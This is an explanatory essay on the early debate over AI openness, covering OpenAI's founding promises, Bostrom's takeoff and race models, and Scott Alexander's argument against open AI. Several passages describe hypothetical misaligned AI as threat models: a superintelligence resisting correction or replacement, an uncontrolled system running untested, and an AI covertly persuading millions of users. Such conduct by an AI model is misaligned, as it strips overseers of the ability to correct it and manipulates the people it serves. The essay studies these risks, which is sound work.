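# The early AI-safety debate about openness, from OpenAI's founding in 2015 to the release of GPT-2 in 2019

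## What AI developers shared in 2015 and what safety writers feared

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. People in the field have long disagreed about how much of their work AI developers should share. The dispute became prominent in December 2015, when entrepreneurs and researchers founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, on the idea that advanced AI would be safer if everyone had it. Writers who worried about AI risk answered that open release could give a dangerous system to the least careful developer. The dispute intensified in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model. The debate returned after 2023, once companies had begun to publish far more capable models for anyone to download.

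### What a project can share

An AI project produces several things that its owners can publish or keep private: papers that explain the method, code to train and run the model, the examples it learns from (the data), and the numbers that hold everything it learns in training (the weights).

Papers, code and weights differ in how much work they leave to the recipient. Someone who has only the paper must write the code, find the data and pay for the computing. Published code saves some of that work. Weights save nearly all of it, because anyone who has them can run the model or train it further without the developer's involvement. "Open weights" are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, whether or not it also publishes the training code and data.

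Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. The weights are a computer file, and a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. A developer that regrets a release can delete the file from its own site, but it usually has no way of finding the copies on other people's machines. It cannot fix faults in those copies either, and the people who hold them can train away the model's safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access can fix the model, watch how people use it, refuse a customer, or switch it off. Papers and code are just as hard to take back as weights, though a reader has to do more work to get a working model from them. In 2015 people argued mostly about code and ideas, and weights became the main issue only later.

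### Why companies published

The big firms already shared much of their work. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers. They sometimes released the source code too, which made it easier for outsiders to replicate and build on their results. All four companies had also released free software platforms that anyone could use to build machine-learning systems. Staff and interns took ideas with them when they moved between employers. Many other companies, particularly those working on applications, shared less. Bostrom gave no counts, so his account supports only this general pattern.

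Recruitment explains much of this openness. Publishing builds a researcher's reputation among peers and future employers, and the most able young researchers have the most to gain from showing what they can do. They therefore preferred employers that let them publish, and Bostrom noted that this gave companies a reason to avoid trade secrecy that had nothing to do with altruism. He listed other commercial motives. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator keeps a head start even after publishing. A firm that does its own research stays able to understand everyone else's. A firm can also give software away to raise demand for something else it sells, such as technical support.

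None of these motives depends on whether the work is safe to publish. A laboratory that published to attract job candidates would have the same reason to keep publishing as its systems grew stronger, and it would risk losing candidates to rivals if it alone stopped.

### The danger as Bostrom described it

The safety writers took much of their picture of advanced AI from *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean intelligence that far exceeds that of people in all areas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on AI risk, ran an online reading group on the book. The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) announced the group in the week of the book's American publication.

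Bostrom's book centres on the control problem, which is how to design an AI system that does what its designers intend. He thought the problem looked hard and that people would get only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing those goals.

How much warning people would have depends on the speed of the transition. A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to vastly superhuman AI so fast that people have little time to react. Bostrom's own term was a fast takeoff, which he put at minutes to days, against months or years for a moderate one and decades or centuries for a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for the reading group, sets out his reasoning, which starts from an equation:

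rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom modeled the rate at which an AI becomes smarter as optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Once an AI reaches human level, it attracts money and staff, so optimization power grows. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and each gain speeds up the next. Recalcitrance might meanwhile stay low, because a project can buy more hardware and a capable machine can quickly read what people have already written. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that he could not exclude a slow one.

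The summary's author did not think the argument held, and doubted the claim that a project at human level would either grow explosively at once or be close to crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spent perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company would gain 0.05 per cent in working time and its next improvement would arrive very slightly sooner. Feedback that small would take a long time to have much effect. The economist Robin Hanson likewise doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. People who took AI risk seriously were thus already disputing the hard takeoff well before anyone used it as a premise against OpenAI.

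### The race dynamic

Bostrom also feared a race dynamic, in which competition pressures developers to cut safety work so as not to fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had described this in a small mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The larger μ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners on safety.

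Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. Against that, it runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance where *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

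*s* = μ/(*en*)

with an upper limit of 1. Take *e* = 1 and μ = 1. Two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

If every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. With the same values of *e* and μ, the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that, in their model, not knowing any team's capabilities is always at least as safe as knowing every team's.

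This matters for openness because rivals can learn from publications how far along a laboratory is. Shared code could have a larger effect, since it may narrow the gap between the first and second laboratories, and in the model a leader with a smaller lead takes less care. But Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in every version of the model, and they warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The model cannot be used to determine which effect of sharing is larger.

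Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, doubted that such a simple model fitted reality well. His comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's summary of Bostrom's pages on collaboration. He argued that safety and capability need not trade off against each other. Customers may reward careful firms, and an AI that has to work closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful at all. If he was right, a crowded field is less alarming than the formula suggests. *Superintelligence 28* itself makes a narrower point. A team that wins by neglecting safety altogether is likely to ruin the world for itself too, so competition should often produce less safety than people want rather than none. The 2013 formula gives the same result, except in the limit where skill counts for nothing.

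### Arguments about openness before OpenAI

Bostrom (2011) had already named the worry about publication in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The paper separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, where an attacker needs the details themselves, from idea hazards, such as the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, where a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Sometimes demonstrating that something can be done is enough to help others do it. By that reasoning, a laboratory that releases a striking result without code still shows its competitors what to pursue.

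The essay catalogued the harms that information can cause without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, but it did not argue for secrecy. Bostrom acknowledged that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. He observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that a country that is unilaterally open, at least in peacetime, ends up militarily stronger. He ended with two possible policies, without choosing between them. Society could decide which fields of knowledge to promote and which to leave alone or even impede, or it could remain committed to free inquiry and accept the resulting harms.

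A year later, the AI developers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued directly for openness. They worked on OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's rather than skill at one task. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) compared building AGI in a top-secret installation with a hand-picked team to building it in public, the way volunteers build the operating system Linux. They thought that no method could guarantee an AGI would be friendly to people and that governments were very unlikely to ban the research, so they looked for ways to improve the odds of a friendly AGI.

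They gave three main reasons for preferring open development, which they called intuitions rather than proof. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They expected outsiders to find mistakes that insiders miss, following the programmers' maxim that with enough eyes on the code, every bug is shallow. They also doubted that secrecy protects anything for long, since someone can subvert a closed group's leadership, an outside power can seize its work by force, or a member can defect and take his knowledge with him.

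Goertzel and Pitt considered the objection that terrorists could take the public code and privately develop it into something terrible. They replied that knowledge of many dangerous technologies is already public, yet terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because their members are seldom people who can turn published science into working machines. They admitted that they had no way to estimate how strong this protection is. A shortage of engineers hinders a group much less if it can download a finished system than if it has only a paper to work from.

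They made two further arguments about speed. First, they wanted many AGIs with roughly shared ethics, so that if one went wrong the others could correct it. They conceded that this would fail if a single system underwent a hard takeoff and left the rest powerless, though they thought the others might respond in time. Second, they wanted serious work to start early, because the same ideas would yield slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022. They thought this would give ethical theory time to keep up, before better tools let people with no interest in ethics rush ahead.

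MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had co-founded OpenCog, but Goertzel and Pitt reported that by 2012 the institute preferred closed development.

### The disagreement in late 2015

Both positions had existed for years when OpenAI was announced. People who favoured openness feared that one company or government would control the most powerful technology in history and use it for its own ends. Spreading the technology widely is a natural remedy for that. Safety writers in Bostrom's line feared an AI that nobody controlled, including its owner. They thought a good owner was little protection while the control problem remained unsolved, and every additional group able to build such a system was another that might switch it on too early.

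The two sides also had different expectations about how quickly advanced AI would develop. If capabilities grow over years, many developers can have systems of similar strength and use them to resist a dangerous one. But if one system surpasses the rest within days, wide access to the code beforehand offers little protection and gives more people the chance to trigger that jump.

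## OpenAI's founding promise and the case for many AIs

OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be widely distributed. They announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015, in the week of the year's main machine-learning conference. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Donors committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

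When OpenAI launched, its written announcement made fairly cautious promises about openness, but Altman promised much more in an interview. People who later argued about whether OpenAI had broken its word often had his version in mind.

### The written promise

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, reprinted OpenAI's founding announcement the day it was published. In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code. They also wrote that OpenAI would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions.

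Encouraging researchers to publish does not commit a laboratory to publishing any particular result. The founders also did not mention data or weights. They were firmer about patents, but patents are already public, so sharing one only means letting others use the invention without paying or being sued.

Brockman and Sutskever added that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" allows OpenAI to hold something back if spreading it would be dangerous. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The copy of the announcement now on the laboratory's site, OpenAI (2015), has "as possible" without "safely", so anyone who reads only that copy will think the founders were less cautious than they were.

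OpenAI's legal papers also leave it free to decide what to release. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes its certificate of incorporation, dated three days before the announcement. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but the document does not define "when applicable". The bylaws of January 2016 give the board general control of the organisation and set no rule about which results to release.

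OpenAI made a stronger commitment in 2016, when it applied to the American tax authority for charitable status. In the application, quoted in Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI said it would regularly release its research results and share the software it developed under open-source licences. It also intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. These commitments are compatible, since only the owner of a program can license it to others, but an owner can also decide not to license later programs.

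OpenAI also wrote in the registration form that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly along the way, and Fortune (2026) found much the same mission statement in the tax filings for 2016 and 2017. Disclosing a project's progress is a different kind of openness from publishing its code. Its benefit is doubtful in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that know one another's capabilities are never safer than teams that know nothing about capabilities.

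### What Altman told Levy

Musk and Altman also gave an interview to Steven Levy, a technology journalist. Scott Alexander quoted long passages from it in *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex essay against the founders' plan. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it to, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" instead of by, say, just Google. He said anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

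Altman's answer goes well beyond encouraging researchers to publish. Taken literally, it covers weights as well as code, including those of a system more intelligent than people. It also lacks the announcement's safety condition, so a laboratory that kept a dangerous system private would have complied with the announcement but broken Altman's assurance.

It is hard to know how firmly Altman meant an interview answer. But the press took the broad reading from the start. Fortune (2015) reported on launch day that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

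Altman also said, to less notice, that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share what they made. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish the changes on the same terms. Without such a condition, Google could take everything OpenAI published, improve it with its own data and computers, and keep the improved version to itself. This was a serious gap if the aim was to stop one company from pulling ahead.

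### Keeping AI from Google alone

On 25 May 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. Musk replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

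The email has no proposal to publish anything. A non-profit can own a technology on the public's behalf and still keep it secret, and the original Manhattan Project was highly secret. Altman did care about spreading the technology, but he wanted OpenAI to be the first to build it. In June he told Musk that the project should build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

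That makes OpenAI another competitor in the race. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues for teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, is *s* = μ/(*en*), which gives a rough estimate of the added risk. With *e* and μ both equal to 1, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. The founders could have replied that rivals have less to fear from a winner that shares its benefits, so the enmity *e* would fall. In the model, it would have to fall by a third among all three teams to offset the risk added by the third team. Nobody knows whether a non-profit could have had that effect on Google.

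The founders kept worrying about who would control AGI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create one, and they warned that the company structure then under negotiation could let Musk become a dictator himself.

### The argument for many AIs

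The founders never wrote out their case as a formal argument, but the interview and the first email contain its steps:

1. AI will surpass human intelligence, and nobody can stop people from building it.
2. If one AI is vastly more powerful than everything else, nothing can counteract it when it malfunctions or when a bad person gets hold of it.
3. Most people are good, and together they can contain the few who are not.
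4. If everyone has AI, most of the AIs will therefore work for good people, who can use them to contain the occasional bad actor.
5. So it is safer for many people to have powerful AI than for one company to have it.

Musk tentatively favoured having many AIs. He described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said "we think probably many is good".

Levy asked Musk and Altman whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil, the villain of the *Austin Powers* films, if he used its technology. Musk called it an excellent question and said they had debated it quite a bit. Altman did not deny that Dr. Evil would get the technology. He thought many AIs were far more likely to stop a bad actor than a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", just as humanity already protects itself against such people through the collective force of everyone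 else. If that single AI went off the rails, or Dr. Evil got hold of it, Altman said, nothing could counteract it.

Altman's worst case includes a machine that goes wrong by itself as well as one with a malicious owner, so he did take the control problem into account. He was betting that having many AIs would help with both dangers.

The bet depends on the AIs being roughly equal in strength. A crowd can restrain a violent man because he is not much stronger than any one person in it. A hard takeoff would remove that condition, as Goertzel and Pitt had conceded when they made much the same case in 2012. Altman's answer to Levy did not address the speed of progress, and Alexander built much of his reply on that omission.

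Altman's argument also requires that the good majority be able to direct their AIs. If the control problem is unsolved, an AI that belongs to a good person will not reliably act in good people's interests. Having many systems also doesn't help much if they are copies of one published program, because every copy will share the original's faults. The argument works better if different groups build different systems, but freely distributing a single strong one gives people less reason to do that.

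Even well-behaved AIs of equal strength might not be enough, because defence can be harder than attack. A thousand honest people with good AI can probably outdo one fraudster with the same AI, but it is much less clear that they could stop one person from releasing an engineered disease, since he needs to succeed only once and they would have to notice in time. Altman's analogy leaves out this difficulty. Ordinary people contain criminals partly because a single criminal can usually do only limited damage, and partly with the help of police and courts. Those institutions would need time to learn to use AI for defence.

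Having many AIs also doesn't require publishing everything. Several competing companies with comparable systems might check one another while keeping their code private. The founders' case for openness depended on the further claim that a single group would otherwise control AI, which was a guess in 2015. Google was strong, but Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also had serious research groups, and all four already published much of their work.

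The founders could still have been right. If AI improved gradually, stayed under its owners' control and favoured defenders at least as much as attackers, then spreading it widely would be a sensible protection against tyranny. But the founders proposed to spread it before anyone knew whether those conditions held. Bostrom examined the argument for many AIs more carefully in his 2016 paper.

### Doubts from outside the safety field

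Some of the first critics had no particular interest in superintelligence. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, was general chair of the conference where OpenAI made its debut. In *OpenAI won’t benefit humanity without data-sharing*, Lawrence (2015) called the plan to publish code and papers admirable but not new, since Google and Facebook had already shared code. All three had hosted parties at the conference to attract researchers.

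Lawrence's main objection was that open algorithms are only a first step. In machine learning, the algorithm is a procedure for learning from examples, and what the finished system can do depends heavily on those examples. Researchers do not program its reactions directly, as people imagine. Two groups that run the same published code on different data will get different systems, and the group with far more data will usually get the better one. A company with the records of hundreds of millions of users therefore gives up little advantage when it publishes an algorithm.

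This is a problem for the many-AIs argument, because the public can't match Google's AI with the code alone if it lacks the data. It also makes the Dr. Evil objection less worrying, since a villain with only the code would lack the data too. Published weights would help both the public and the villain, because weights already contain what a model has learned from its data. OpenAI had said nothing specific about weights, so Lawrence's criticism fits the written promise better than Altman's.

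OpenAI said it aimed to benefit humanity as a whole. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who studies the ethics of automation, asked in MIT Technology Review (2015) who gets to define a good outcome. He noted that some of OpenAI's backers were known for libertarian views, which the wider public might not share. He also thought that things could still go wrong without a profit motive, and he considered Tesla's decision to test its self-driving technology on public roads ethically questionable.

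The founders' partial answer was that if everyone has AI and uses it as an extension of their own will, no committee has to define the good outcome for them. But distributing AI this way also reflects a view about how society should work, as the founders acknowledged when they invoked "the spirit of liberty". Someone who would rather have a government restrict dangerous systems cannot opt out once a private group has published one. Lin's question therefore applies to broad distribution as much as to secrecy, and a non-profit's board has no more public mandate than a company's.

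### What OpenAI released in 2016

OpenAI's best-known releases in its first full year were two pieces of software for other researchers. Gym, published in April 2016, is a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The problems include simple control tasks and old Atari games, and researchers could compare their algorithms on them. Universe, released that December, let a program operate games, websites and other software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Both fit the plans in OpenAI's tax application, which included training a single agent to solve a wide variety of games.

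Gym and Universe fitted the written promise well, since OpenAI gave away working code that anyone could use, including researchers at Google. They are weaker evidence for Altman's promise, because releasing two popular tools does not show that a laboratory releases everything it develops. The releases also did little to test the argument about bad actors. Both tools were for training and measuring AI systems, so a bad actor who downloaded them would still have had to build the AI.

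On an early "About" page, written when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI said it shared its work through conference papers, blog posts and open-source tools. It promised never to keep information private for private benefit, although in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. That expectation was consistent with "as is possible safely", but it contradicted Altman's assurance that everything would be available to everyone.

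## Scott Alexander's argument against open AI and the replies

Altman's promise to make everything available to everyone alarmed Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He responded on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, with *Should AI Be Open?*, which begins with a parable about nuclear weapons.

In the parable, a group of rich and learned people in the 1920s fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. Uranium is scarce enough for one country to corner the supply, so they design a bomb that needs none. Anyone can build it from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a mistake in building it will usually blow up the hemisphere. They send instructions to every household so that no country has a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

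### The careful developer and the careless one

Alexander expected that nobody could control the first superintelligence, so he thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil was the wrong worry. If anybody could control it, even Dr. Evil, Alexander would "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

He proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and he will test his system for as long as it takes to be confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Alexander's argument about them runs roughly as follows:

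1. It is faster to build an AI without years of testing, so Dr. Amoral wins any race in which the two start level.
2. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers understand the danger and join his team.
3. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral has it too, and the head start is gone.
4. Dr. Amoral then switches the system on while Dr. Good is still testing it.
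5. If AI improves very quickly and is hard to control, an untested system will probably destroy humanity.
6. Openness can stop one group from holding all the power, but that danger is much smaller than extinction.
7. So developers should not make such AI open.

The third step resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader who knows that a rival has caught up takes no precautions at all. Alexander's Dr. Good is more principled and keeps testing, but this makes no difference because someone else has stopped waiting.

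Alexander wrote that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the speed of AI research. This can happen even if most developers are careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each group able to build a dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of running it untested, independently of the others. The chance that at least one group does so is about 14 per cent with three groups and about 64 per cent with twenty.

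Some readers doubted that OpenAI would add many groups to the race. A commenter on Slate Star Codex called Murphy pointed out that AI researchers already shared nearly everything. A classmate of his had used published papers to write a translation program that scored only a few points below Google's. Murphy argued that Dr. Evil could do much the same by subscribing to the journals and hiring half a dozen computer science graduates. Another reader, quiot, was an academic AI researcher who knew many of the people involved and expected OpenAI to do excellent but ordinary research that was nowhere near dangerous.

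Alexander accepted Murphy's point about translation software, but he was worried because the people most concerned about AI safety had decided to promote safety by giving superintelligent AI away. He also agreed with another reader that such AI was probably at least 40 years off. His argument is therefore strongest against Altman's promise about future systems, and it gives little reason to object to the tools OpenAI released in 2016.

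### Takeoff speed and control

The fifth step has two conditions, a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem. Alexander took both from Bostrom but made his own arguments for them.

Alexander based his case for a hard takeoff on evolution. It took some twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On a scale based on the evolutionary work each brain required, he guessed that a cow might score 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100, with nearly all the differences that matter in practice falling within the last small fraction of the scale. He also thought that human intelligence had stopped growing for trivial reasons that wouldn't limit a computer, such as the difficulty of getting a larger head through the birth canal. Once researchers had the few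 principles needed for an AI as smart as a cow, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

A reader called Gbdub objected that whales have enormous brains but have not developed advanced technology. Adding neurons to a cow's brain might only produce a clever cow. The evolutionary record supports Alexander's argument only if humans became more intelligent than apes mostly because their brains grew, and he offered little evidence for that beyond the correlation between brain size and intelligence.

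Alexander began his argument about control with the programmers' complaint that computers do what people tell them to do instead of what people meant. His example was Google Maps, which still occasionally directed someone over a cliff after tens of millions of people had used it. Google can correct a map, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction, so developers would have to find its faults while it was still weak. If it went quickly from cow-level to superhuman intelligence, they would learn little about the strong version from testing the weak one.

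Takeoff can be fast or slow, and control can be easy or hard. Alexander's views on most of the four combinations are clear, although he did not set them out in a table.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness helps. Many people have similar AIs, and nobody gains great power by owning the only one. | Openness may be tolerable, because people have time to adjust many AIs until they cooperate. |
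| **Fast takeoff** | Openness is dangerous. The AI obeys its owner, so Dr. Evil becomes a real threat and nobody should give him the research. | Openness is disastrous. Dr. Amoral runs an untested system and nobody can correct it. |

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if takeoff is slow. Many AIs would then be about equally advanced, and the main question would be who controlled them. He did not separately discuss the case where takeoff is slow but AI is hard to control, and that entry in the table is the least certain. A slow takeoff helps only if people use the extra time to find and fix faults, and a careless developer with a published system might not do this. But other people would at least see the damage from early failures before the systems became too strong to stop.

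Two versions of the essay differ on how likely it is that AI will progress quickly and be hard to control. On the current page, Alexander asks what follows if progress is not slow and control is not easy. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Slate Star Codex essay, he states that "we live in a different world", one in which AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very difficult to control. The copy probably keeps the original wording, because early commenters on the blog quoted sentences that now appear only in the copy. The later wording is easier to defend, because someone who thinks a hard takeoff is unlikely can still refuse to gamble on it. The original wording required Alexander to show that one would happen.

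A reader named Daniel thought OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing its findings. If even an AI as smart as a rat turned out to be full of unexpected faults, everyone would have good evidence for regulating the whole field. Alexander replied that some faults appear only at human level. Evolution gave animals a desire for sex, which reliably produced offspring until humans became clever enough to invent contraceptives. Similarly, a dog that wants to make its owner happy will lick him, a person with the same goal will buy him a present, and a superintelligence might open his skull and attach electrodes to the pleasure centre of his brain.

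Alexander's reply shows why reassuring results from weak systems might mislead people, but alarming results would still be useful. Dr. Good can also publish the faults he found without publishing the program, so Daniel's argument supports openness about safety more than it supports the open release Altman had promised.

### Is monopoly the lesser danger?

Even in a hard takeoff, a person might accept some risk of extinction to avoid permanent tyranny. Alexander therefore had to show that monopoly was much less bad than extinction, and he went through the ways it might do harm.

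Alexander compared a company that dominated AI with Microsoft, whose Windows system nearly every computer user once needed. People feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He doubted that AI would be only for the rich, since copying software costs almost nothing and companies already gave complex products away. If a company became too powerful, he argued, the government could break it up or regulate it. A company could overpower the government only if its AI grew too quickly for officials to react, and he had already argued that openness would not help in that case.

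That left the possibility that Google might secretly build an AI stronger than the American government. Alexander preferred constitutional government to rule by Larry Page, Google's co-founder, but he did not think rule by Page was comparable to the destruction of the human race. He added that the United States had once been the only country with nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly did not press its advantage.

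These reassurances are weaker if a government owns the AI than if a company does. Alexander relied on governments to restrain companies, and for a government he had only the precedent of the American nuclear monopoly. That monopoly ended when the Soviet Union got the bomb, but the owner of a superintelligence might be able to stop rivals from ever catching up.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2016), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued against relying on regulation. The paper defended a petition calling for openness about how AI works and what people use it for, including through open-source AI. Hibbard thought AI's complexity made it an ideal subject for regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the agencies meant to regulate them. Many internet services were already free because advertisers and political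 campaigns paid to influence the users. An AI that conversed with millions of people could slip persuasion into ordinary talk and create subtle peer pressure, and its owner might eventually control society without confronting the government. Hibbard feared this outcome most because it would follow naturally from what companies were already doing.

This makes the Windows comparison look weaker. Microsoft's customers could see that they were overpaying or that a rival's product was better, but people whose views an AI has gradually shaped may not realize they have a reason to complain.

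An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose that openness raises the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of monopoly by 15. Let *E* be the badness of extinction and *M* the badness of monopoly. Openness pays only if

0.15*M* > 0.05*E*

which means that monopoly must be more than a third as bad as extinction. Alexander thought it was nowhere near that bad, so on these numbers he would reject openness.

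The 5 points depend on how likely a fast takeoff is to coincide with a hard control problem. They could come from a 25 per cent chance of such a world, in which openness raises the risk of extinction by 20 points. Someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent gets an increase of only 1 point. If openness still lowers the chance of monopoly by 15 points, it does more good than harm whenever monopoly is more than a fifteenth as bad as extinction. Two people can therefore agree on how bad tyranny would be and still disagree about openness because they expect different takeoffs.

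Not everyone accepted Alexander's ranking either. A reader called Dr Dealgood would rather risk many uncontrolled AIs than let "any one lunatic have a monopoly", and cited the saying "Give me liberty or give me death." Murphy answered that an evil ruler would at least have human values, however twisted, and was unlikely to destroy everything that makes up humanity, while an uncontrolled AI might do far more horrifying things than an evil human would. Their disagreement is partly about how long a monopoly would last. Later generations might recover from a temporary monopoly but not from extinction, though a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might never lose power.

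### Whether computing power protects anyone

In the parable, people can destroy the world because they no longer need uranium. Several of Alexander's critics thought that AI did need a similarly scarce resource, computing power. A reader named Ruben argued that publishing software that can break strong encryption by trying every key does not help an amateur who has no supercomputer. He thought early superhuman AI might likewise remain with the few who could afford the hardware and electricity.

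Another reader, haishan, used the same point against the hard takeoff. If one computer can simulate a million neurons at a certain speed, simulating a billion at that speed takes a thousand computers, even if the work divides perfectly among them, so adding zeros to the number of neurons would be expensive. Alexander replied that Moore's law, the tendency of chips to hold twice as many transistors about every two years, would soon remove small bottlenecks, and that somebody might simply buy the thousand computers.

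Moore's law is too slow to produce a hard takeoff. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about twenty years. A developer can add computing power much faster by buying more computers, but only if they aren't already using all the machines they can get.

Hibbard expected the winner of the race to be in that position. He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing on a scale available to only a few institutions, and that a system able to win would already use its machines fairly efficiently, so neither its computing power nor its efficiency could then increase explosively. He also cited Matt Mahoney's argument that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing, and that an AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which takes time.

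He also argued from biology. In mammals, the network diameter of the brain, a measure of how many connections separate its parts, stays at about 2.6 even though brain volume varies ten-thousandfold. To keep it there, larger brains need more connections per neuron. If AI works like a mammal's brain, ten times as many neurons will need more than ten times as many connections, so the next step up will take more resources than Alexander's example suggests.

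Hibbard's argument works if hardware is the last thing developers are missing. But they might have plenty of hardware for years before anyone finds a good method. The first human-level AI could then run on a small part of the available computing power, and its owner could expand it very quickly. In 2016 nobody knew whether the hardware or the method would come first.

If Hibbard was right that only a few institutions could afford to run a dangerous AI, openness would add danger only through groups that could afford the computing but did not yet know how to build the AI. Anyone else would either lack the machines to use the published plans or already know how to build it. Alexander's concern about the most careless person in the world would then become a concern about the most careless organisation with a very large budget. His own example allows for this, since Dr. Amoral runs the plans on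 "his supercomputer". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, included the same limit in *Clopen AI* (2016), where she warned against releasing all the code for an AGI because anyone with enough computational power could run it.

A reader called Nebu thought the limit was not very reassuring, because one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to doom humanity. Ruben replied that, if so, OpenAI changed little, since several companies and governments were already trying to build better AI. Both were partly right. If each group has a 5 per cent chance of a reckless launch, as assumed earlier, going from three groups to six raises the chance of at least one such launch from about 14 to about 26 per cent. That is a serious increase, but far smaller than if anybody with a computer could join in.

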